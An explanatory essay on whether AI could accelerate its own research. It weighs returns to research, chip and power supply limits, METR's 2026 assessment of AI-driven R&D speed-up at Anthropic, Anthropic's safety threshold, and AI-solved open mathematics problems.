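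For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07. Each year, AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient at tasks it could already do, while companies' research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. For the share of tasks AI can do, he estimates a return of 3.45. He uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete in half of its attempts, with length measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes just under half of this growth to better software. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do.

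Both returns exceed 1, but the first only just. When Tadepalli varied the inputs within plausible ranges, progress sustained its own acceleration in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. He warns that the 49 per cent isn't the probability that progress will do so in reality. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of simulations, and researchers also know least about it. Estimates of its growth range from about 9 per cent a year to more than threefold a year.

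His result for the share of tasks seems less secure than it first appears, because he assumes that AI takes over research tasks in order of length. Deciding which experiment to run next might take a researcher an hour but remain beyond AI for years. If there are many tasks like that, people's share of the work will stop shrinking. The model also leaves out experimental compute, which could slow progress further. On the other hand, it treats AI's potential to choose research directions better than any person could only as greater efficiency at an existing task, which limits how much that ability can add to progress.

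Still, full automation isn't the only milestone that matters, because in the model AI progress can accelerate even if people always do part of the research, as long as their share shrinks quickly enough.

### How fast do returns diminish?

Thorstad thinks people who expect an intelligence explosion underrate diminishing returns. He argues that it makes little difference whether people or AI systems do the research, because the easy discoveries run out either way. He accepts that AI has one advantage over people, who struggle to master an ever-growing body of knowledge. But even a small fall in research productivity adds up over many rounds of self-improvement.

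His main example is the chip industry. Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18. Companies kept up the pace only by spending far more on research.

Although this is Thorstad's best example of diminishing returns, it is better evidence that a feedback loop could sustain itself. It shows that returns diminished, but not fast enough to stop the loop. Research effort increased 18-fold, which is just over four doublings, while chips doubled about 21 times. The return to research was therefore about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Forethought cites similar estimates of 5 to 7 for computer hardware. A return that high would have been more than enough for self-sustaining acceleration if chips had been able to do all of their own research.

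He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and predicting the shapes of proteins. On the ECI, too, each tripling of training compute adds about seven points.

Whether this prevents acceleration depends on how much each point adds to research effort. If each point raises effort by the same percentage, linear gains in the score produce exponential growth in effort. If each point instead adds the work of a fixed number of researchers, the percentage gain shrinks as AI improves, and the feedback weakens. The calibration can't show which is right, because its 9 per cent is an average over one period.

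Thorstad's stronger argument is that past growth doesn't show how long growth will last. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. Population growth has slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. The return to AI research must also fall eventually, as Forethought accepts, because there is some limit to what software can do on a fixed number of chips, though nobody knows how far away that limit is.

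A gradual fall could still leave room for a lot of progress. In the example where the number of papers needed grows by half with each doubling, the growth factor might itself rise by 5 per cent each time, from 1.5 to 1.575 and so on. If so, the diminishing returns compound, as Thorstad says they would, and the eighth doubling takes slightly longer than the seventh. But by the end of the seventh, eight months after the start, the software is already 128 times as efficient.

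## What does an AI system still need from the rest of the economy?

The AI researchers in that example needed only time to write papers. Real ones also need chips, electricity, money, data and experiments, and a parent system can make few of these itself. If progress stalls without these inputs, the outside world's contribution stays large even when AI does all the thinking.

### The suppliers behind one training run

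OpenAI trained its GPT-4.5 model in 2024, probably between May and September. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At the usual rental price of about $2 per chip per hour, 70,000 chips for 120 days would have cost about $400 million.

OpenAI owned hardly any AI chips at the time, so it rented these chips from Microsoft, which ran them in Goodyear, Arizona. Nvidia designed them, but TSMC made them in Taiwan, with memory from companies such as SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC prints its most advanced circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and ASML gets their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a utility had to deliver 28 to 70 megawatts for the chips alone. Each of these eight companies also has many suppliers of its own.

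Most companies in the chain had finished their part before training began. During the run, OpenAI mainly needed electricity and people to keep the machines working. Bostrom's definition of crossover excludes help that arrived before the project started, so by his count the chip makers contributed little to this run. But if a successor needs ten times as many chips, its project has to wait for new work from almost every company in the chain.

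### Experiments use most of the computing

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, broadly defined to include small trial runs, unreleased models and the production of training data. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so part of it is a projection.

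Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs accounted for about 23 per cent of spending on research computing at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, in twelve-month periods that ended in 2025. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often between trial runs.

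Other people's ideas replace only some of a project's own experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai trail the leading companies, so they could have saved on experiments by copying what had worked elsewhere. Yet MiniMax spent roughly three times as much on experiments as on final training runs, and Z.ai roughly seven times as much. Epoch AI also points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's method would need a new training run of perhaps three months to use it.

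Spending has grown quickly since then. OpenAI's research computing was on course to cost about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the company has committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds for 2026. Some people who expect a very fast takeoff still expect experiments to need a lot of computing. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years, gives 35 per cent of the leading company's computing to experiments and only 5 to 10 per cent to running the AIs that do the research.

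### Chips, power and money

The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing used in training runs has grown faster, by four to five times a year since 2010. The leading companies can outpace the total for a while, because most AI chips currently do other work. If these companies use 40 per cent of the world's AI computing and their use grows 4.5-fold a year, they would need all of it in about three years. After that, their use could grow only as fast as the total. Spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that building much faster would require dramatic economic changes.

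Companies have also used more computing power by training models for longer. The length of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months probably aren't worthwhile, because a project that started later with better chips and methods could overtake them. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027.

Power is another limit. In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency says slow grid connections are holding back the growth of data centres, along with shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit.

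These limits will matter more if computing capacity keeps growing at its recent pace of 3.3 times a year. Five more years of that would multiply capacity almost 400-fold. Even if chips became ten times as energy-efficient, AI facilities would then need nearly 40 times as much power as they use today, so growth will probably slow before then. Local opposition may also slow it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

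Anthropic's plans show how much money computing takes. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and has committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, which is about what Forlini's figures add up to with Anthropic's SpaceX deals and the leases for its own planned data centres included. Even the lower total is about eight years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

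Anthropic gets most of its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. It warns in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Its own data centres would make it less dependent on them, but other companies will still provide the buildings and power. Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. That loop would cover only research, and Anthropic would still buy chips with money from customers and investors, much as Hall's trade argument implies.

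A parent system can do more to supply data, because it can use computing to write practice problems, check answers and filter text for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering probably gives a one-off gain, while AI could go on designing new training tasks. But AI can't generate records of how a factory or hospital works without access to one.

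### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

If AI provides far more thinking while the number of chips stays the same, progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month. If every result takes one researcher and one experiment, another 900 researchers add nothing. But they add a great deal if they can plan one experiment carefully enough to replace ten hasty ones.

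The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The table shows how much research output would rise if computing stayed fixed and the two inputs started out equally important.

| σ | Ten times the thinking | A thousand times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain |
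| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |

The last two rows differ by less than half with ten times the thinking, but tenfold with a thousand times. So we can't learn much about a laboratory with a million AI researchers by studying laboratories where AI helps a little.

In July 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how much computing AI companies buy per employee. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If computing can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by buying far more of it per employee. At a σ of 2.58, a company would buy six times as much per employee whenever pay doubled relative to the price of computing, while at a σ of zero it would buy the same amount per employee as before. Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind,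 Anthropic or DeepSeek.

The first model gave a σ of 2.58, which makes thinking and computing strong substitutes. The second model counted experiments close to the size of the company's largest model instead of raw computing. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models need a hundred times as much, each such experiment costs ten times more. This model gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

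We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. The second model therefore has nearly the same quantity on both sides of its equation, and its close fit to the data means little. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first result is also fragile. When they calculated the price of computing differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements.

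If σ is below 1, a fixed number of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers a project runs. Self-sustaining acceleration would then be possible only if each discovery made the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could have set off the same acceleration without AI.

Small experiments offer a way around the limit on computing. If researchers can predict how a method will work in a full-sized model from a trial a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand trials with the computing that one full-sized trial would use. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI won't make such predictions any better than people do. If AI does predict better, more thinking will yield more useful experiments from the same chips.

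### Improvements that need large models

Small trials can also mislead. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements had each reduced the computing needed by less than half. Even after they added estimates from other studies, the total efficiency gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

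Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the older network design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the trend continued up to the computing budgets of 2023, the LSTM would have needed about 350 times as much.

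The other change that helped more at larger scale was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Together, these two changes account for more than ten of the nearly twelve doublings in efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Their models were tiny by current standards, so the figure of 350 depends on a long extrapolation. The researchers also considered no methods later than 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length.

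If these findings are broadly right, researchers and chip makers deserve joint credit for much of what people call algorithmic progress. A company that switched from LSTMs to transformers but kept using very little computing would have gained perhaps twentyfold in a decade, less than the gain from better hardware. A chip shortage would also make such methods harder to discover, because a method that helps greatly at full scale may show little benefit in a small trial.

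The measured pace of progress also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same improvement, which halves the computing each one needs. These models seem to become about 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but no more efficient after the first one when compared with a transformer without the improvement. So a fast historical trend doesn't show that a parent system can find equally large gains on the chips its project already has.

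### Three loops with different delays

AI can also help provide the chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI can write better AI software, design better chips, or work with robots to build more chip factories.

| Loop | Main delay | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | Mostly the project's own staff and chips |
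| Chip technology | Many months to make enough of the new chips | Chip designers, factories and equipment makers |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | Mining, construction, energy and much of the rest of industry |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate AI research first, then chip technology, then chip production. An AI company can watch its own researchers and use their work as training data. Chip technology is harder to automate because much of the knowledge belongs to specialists at other companies, who pass it on from master to apprentice, and because testing a new process takes physical experiments. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many new chips as already exist would take about a year.

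The loops that need the most outside help are also the most likely to keep accelerating. Leaving aside regulation and conflict, Davidson and colleagues put the chance of continued acceleration at about 50 per cent for software alone, 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent when chip production is added. These are rough judgements, but the order makes sense because robots that can build more robots and factories remove the hardware shortage that might stop the software loop.

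A software explosion could stay within one company. An explosion that also needed better chips would involve firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and one that needed more factories as well would spread over much of the industrial world. Davidson and colleagues also describe a mixed case, in which software improves about a thousandfold, slows down, and speeds up again only when new hardware arrives.

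### Making do with existing chips

People who expect a software explosion reply that a project may not need new chips, because better algorithms let it run more AI researchers on the chips it has. A company can also move chips from serving customers to research. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching physical limits, though this estimate is very uncertain.

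An AI could certainly get more research out of existing hardware by reducing waste. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory learns nothing useful from three quarters of its experiments and its chips stand idle half the time. An AI that always chose useful experiments and kept the chips busy would get eight times as much research out of the same hardware. Better choices and scheduling could add nothing beyond that, a limit similar to the five-times limit.

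Some of the remaining experiments also have to happen one after another. The economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI that there is a limit to how much any number of engineers can improve an assembly line in five minutes. AI systems doing research face a similar limit when they need the result of one training run before they can design the next. They also run on the same chips as the experiments, so their thinking uses computing power that experiments could have used.

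Cunningham and colleagues respond to the finding about scale by suggesting that companies may have discovered methods that work best in large models because they kept buying more chips and had little reason to look for anything else. With a fixed number of chips, they would look for methods that get more out of small training runs. This is reasonable, but nobody has tested it properly. University researchers have always had small computing budgets, and the measured gains for small models still came slowly. A project with thousands of AI researchers might do much better than universities did, though it would be looking for kinds of methods that people have already searched for.

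Existing chips therefore probably allow a burst of software progress, perhaps a large one. A much longer acceleration is less well supported, because it would require thinking to replace experiments to a degree far beyond anything in the data. The companies' spending on chips is some evidence against it, although they also need chips to serve customers. During a burst on existing chips, the parent system could do most of the new work, since other companies would already have supplied the hardware. Once the project needed more chips, its pace would again depend on how fast other companies could build them.

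## How much do AI systems speed up the companies that build them?

AI companies have begun to publish figures for how much their own systems help them, and these figures depend heavily on what is measured. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff thought AI made them about twelve times as fast at their own work, while METR estimated that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. Both estimates could be right, because improving a model depends on more than how fast staff work.

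### Programmers who felt faster

METR's 2025 trial, one of the projects behind its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), measured how much time AI saved experienced programmers. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent. They took 19 per cent longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

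METR (2026) later collected new data with better tools. Developers from the original trial now finished tasks about 18 per cent sooner with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent sooner, though neither result was clearly different from zero. The true gain was probably larger, because some developers disliked working without AI so much that they withheld some tasks from the experiment.

The original result is weak evidence about today's models, but it's still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed, because the developers got even the direction of the effect wrong.

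People's reluctance to work without AI also makes this kind of trial harder to run. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by comparing two models. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up on this task.

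The pilot comes close to measuring how much more a new system helps than the one before it, which is the quantity Good's argument depends on. But it covers only one task, with an easily measured goal. It also counts only people's active hours, so it can't show how much faster research would go when people spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

### More code and more ideas

Anthropic staff's estimates of their gains from AI have risen quickly. A November 2025 thread quoted by the forum user wunan reported that the heaviest users of Anthropic's models estimated their own gain at a median of twofold and a mean of over threefold. In a March 2026 poll of research staff, the median was fourfold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an average of twelvefold from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji. The respondents and questions differed between these polls,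 and METR treated the latest one as very loose evidence.

Code is easier to count but harder to interpret. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of Anthropic's merged code by August. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code. AI makes writing code so easy that people produce a lot of it that isn't worth much.

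The eightfold rise in code per engineer supports this. The discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa on what that rise implies for research includes a limiting case. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on code, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding took no time, they could finish twice as many projects, so they would produce only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers are now using much more code per project or doing different kinds of projects.

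Some of the new work is valuable. According to Brinsa, a researcher told METR that testing an idea used to take one or two days of programming, so people left some ideas untested, and that they now test far more. Neither the share of code written by AI nor the time saved on old tasks measures this benefit.

People still have to choose which ideas to try. Favaro and Clark write in an essay for Anthropic that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remains much worse at choosing goals. METR's tests of judgement support this, since its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

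The share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding models has increased 100-fold. This shows that the company relies on these models much more than before, but their effect on its research could be large or small.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly expected AI to progress from assistant to autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would happen next, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable systems for internal use. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR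 later studied.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on capability progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. Together they worked roughly as many hours as 2.5 full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

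METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that a computer can grade. METR said a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising, and not everyone on its team agreed with the central estimate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which is based on test results. Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

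The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that when METR tried different assumptions about the spread of difficulty among the test tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased internal models that came later kept improving quickly, so a single jump no longer fits. Before METR published its report, Anthropic had estimated speed-ups of about 1.5 and 1.7 times in its own documents. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

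A jump could still explain part of the acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to "human research, not AI assistance", in a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The researchers involved told Anthropic in interviews that the models available at the time hadn't helped much.

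### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI had since become the main cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

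We can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what is missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, since METR says much of what it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations.

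Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. If that is the real reason, some of its recent improvements are staying inside the company, as Yudkowsky expected.

METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

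#### A late gain from reasoning models

One reason to doubt the 80 per cent is that the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. This training teaches models to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, progress at the frontier had already accelerated once, by about 90 per cent in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. nostalgebraist argues that this acceleration was mostly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until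 late 2025. Each company therefore sped up about twofold once, at different times.

This is a serious objection, because hardly anyone attributes OpenAI's doubling to AI assistance. The doubling shows that a company's progress can double, and stay at the faster pace, without much help from its own models. METR's evidence that AI became the main cause during 2026 might answer the objection, but most of that evidence is secret.

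### Why twelvefold becomes twofold

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains how the two numbers could be consistent. She starts with the doubling of capability progress and works out how much faster researchers would have to be.

Training compute hasn't accelerated, so better software must provide all the extra growth. If software and training compute each used to provide half, software must now provide three times as much for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

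If researchers' work and experimental compute matter equally for software, and only the researchers speed up, software progress rises with the square root of their speed. They would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast for software to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times.

The same calculation shows why faster coding alone speeds up progress so little. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time, and AI reduces that time to zero. The table compares this with AI that makes all their work twelve times as fast, ignoring that new ideas get harder to find.

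| | Coding takes no time | All work is 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' work | 2 times as fast | 12 times as fast |
| Software progress | 1.4 times as fast | 3.5 times as fast |
| Capability progress | 1.2 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |

Even if coding were instant, capability progress would be only about 20 per cent faster. To double the pace, AI has to speed up nearly everything researchers do, including planning experiments and interpreting results. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have matched this by hiring any number of people, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person.

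She notes that her estimate of 10 is surprisingly close to the staff's own estimate of 12. I give this agreement little weight because people are poor judges of their own speed and her calculation assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration.

### Who gets credit for the extra chips?

Cotra's calculation also assumes that experimental compute kept growing at its old pace, which Tadepalli doubts. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them.

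Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(researchers' work)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers three times as productive, and Anthropic triples its experimental compute in response, software progress triples. Without the extra compute, researchers would have to become more than seven times as productive to achieve the same result.

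When both inputs grow by the same factor, the exponents determine each one's share of the credit, which is 55 per cent for the researchers' extra productivity and 45 per cent for the chips. Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by 55 per cent gives AI 44 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli's main conclusion is that AI's share falls below half.

The result depends on Anthropic being able to get enough chips without paying much more for them. If chips were scarce, it would have bought fewer, and AI would deserve more of the credit. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power was holding the company back. But that may only mean that Anthropic was buying what it needed.

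METR and Tadepalli could both be right. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, it would have had no reason to buy them without the AI. Removing the AI would then lose the full 80 per cent, even though AI directly supplied only 44 per cent, because the AI and the chips are complements.

Better data on compute would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company allocates its computing power, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. But during METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

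### Anthropic's threshold

The size of the speed-up matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to more compute or other inputs.

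Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in it was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public report would have been more informative if it had described the speed-up as about two rather than less than two.

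METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then, and says the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's review of the February report had already criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

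In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic already had. On 10 November the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

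Neither this wording nor METR's estimate establishes how large the speed-up is now. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in METR's comparison period, it could double from that pace without reaching the policy's threshold.

### One model, many copies or the whole company

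METR's twofold figure describes the whole company, including its researchers, its chips and everything it learns from outside. The 80 per cent is AI's share of the *increase*, so its share of Anthropic's total progress is smaller. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the 2, or 40 per cent.

The next table repeats this calculation for the range of speeds METR considered plausible, using both METR's estimate of AI's part and the one based on Tadepalli's argument.

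| Pace compared with before | AI's share of total progress, using METR's 80 per cent | AI's share, using 44 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 18 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 2 times | 40 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 3 times | 53 per cent | 29 per cent |

These shares are slightly too low, because AI already helped a little during the earlier period. Still, AI supplies more than half of the progress in only one of the six cases, so Anthropic has probably not reached anything like Bostrom's crossover.

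Even these shares are for all the AI that Anthropic used, including several generations of Claude. They also depend on a great many copies, and one copy would make almost no difference. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their systems with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do.

To estimate one model's contribution, we need to know how much progress would slow if the company had to go back to the previous model. METR's pilot gives a very rough idea. If losing Fable 5 meant returning to Opus 4.6, and all research work slowed as much as that one task did, researchers would get about 45 per cent less done. In Greenblatt's model, software progress would then slow by about 28 per cent. If software now provides three quarters of Anthropic's capability growth, as in the example where its contribution has to triple, total progress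 would slow by about a fifth.

The true figure could easily be half or double that, because one programming task is a poor guide to all research. Without the best model, the staff would still have Opus 4.6, so much of what people call AI's contribution would remain.

People also still direct the work. METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life". If AI begins to make such contributions, Anthropic could depend much less on its researchers' time but still need just as many chips.

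## Can one system do what a research community has not?

Company-wide figures combine an AI system's work with that of its users, so they don't measure what the system could do largely by itself. A clearer comparison is how AI systems do, with little help, on problems that researchers had left unsolved. In 2026, AI systems solved or made progress on hundreds of such problems in mathematics, computer science and cryptography. They did much worse on open problems in AI research, which matter more for building a successor.

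### Four thousand open problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them. OpenAI says a single AI agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

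Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts took as long, each success used the equivalent of about 32 hours. Retraction Watch (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project (2026) reported that about 45 per cent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof.

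OpenAI had published a smaller set in August. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found the solutions, using roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it also wrote proofs for the proof checker Lean. Willison (2026) took the $2,000 to be the cost per problem and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success. If ten attempts failed for every success, as in October, a solution would have cost about $22,000, still much less than a mathematician's yearly salary.

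A problem can stay open for decades because it is hard, or because hardly anyone has worked on it. With 4,000 problems on the list, some of OpenAI's successes were probably on neglected problems. *About FrontierMath* describes a set of open problems that Epoch AI sorts by significance, based on mathematicians' opinions. But neglect can't explain every success. Epoch AI also says that by July 2026 AI had made significant contributions on its own, for example to the unit distance problem, a famous question about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

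### The cheapest way to connect a network

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cables joining a group of towns. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that makes no random choices and always finds one in linear time, so doubling the number of possible links only about doubles the running time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

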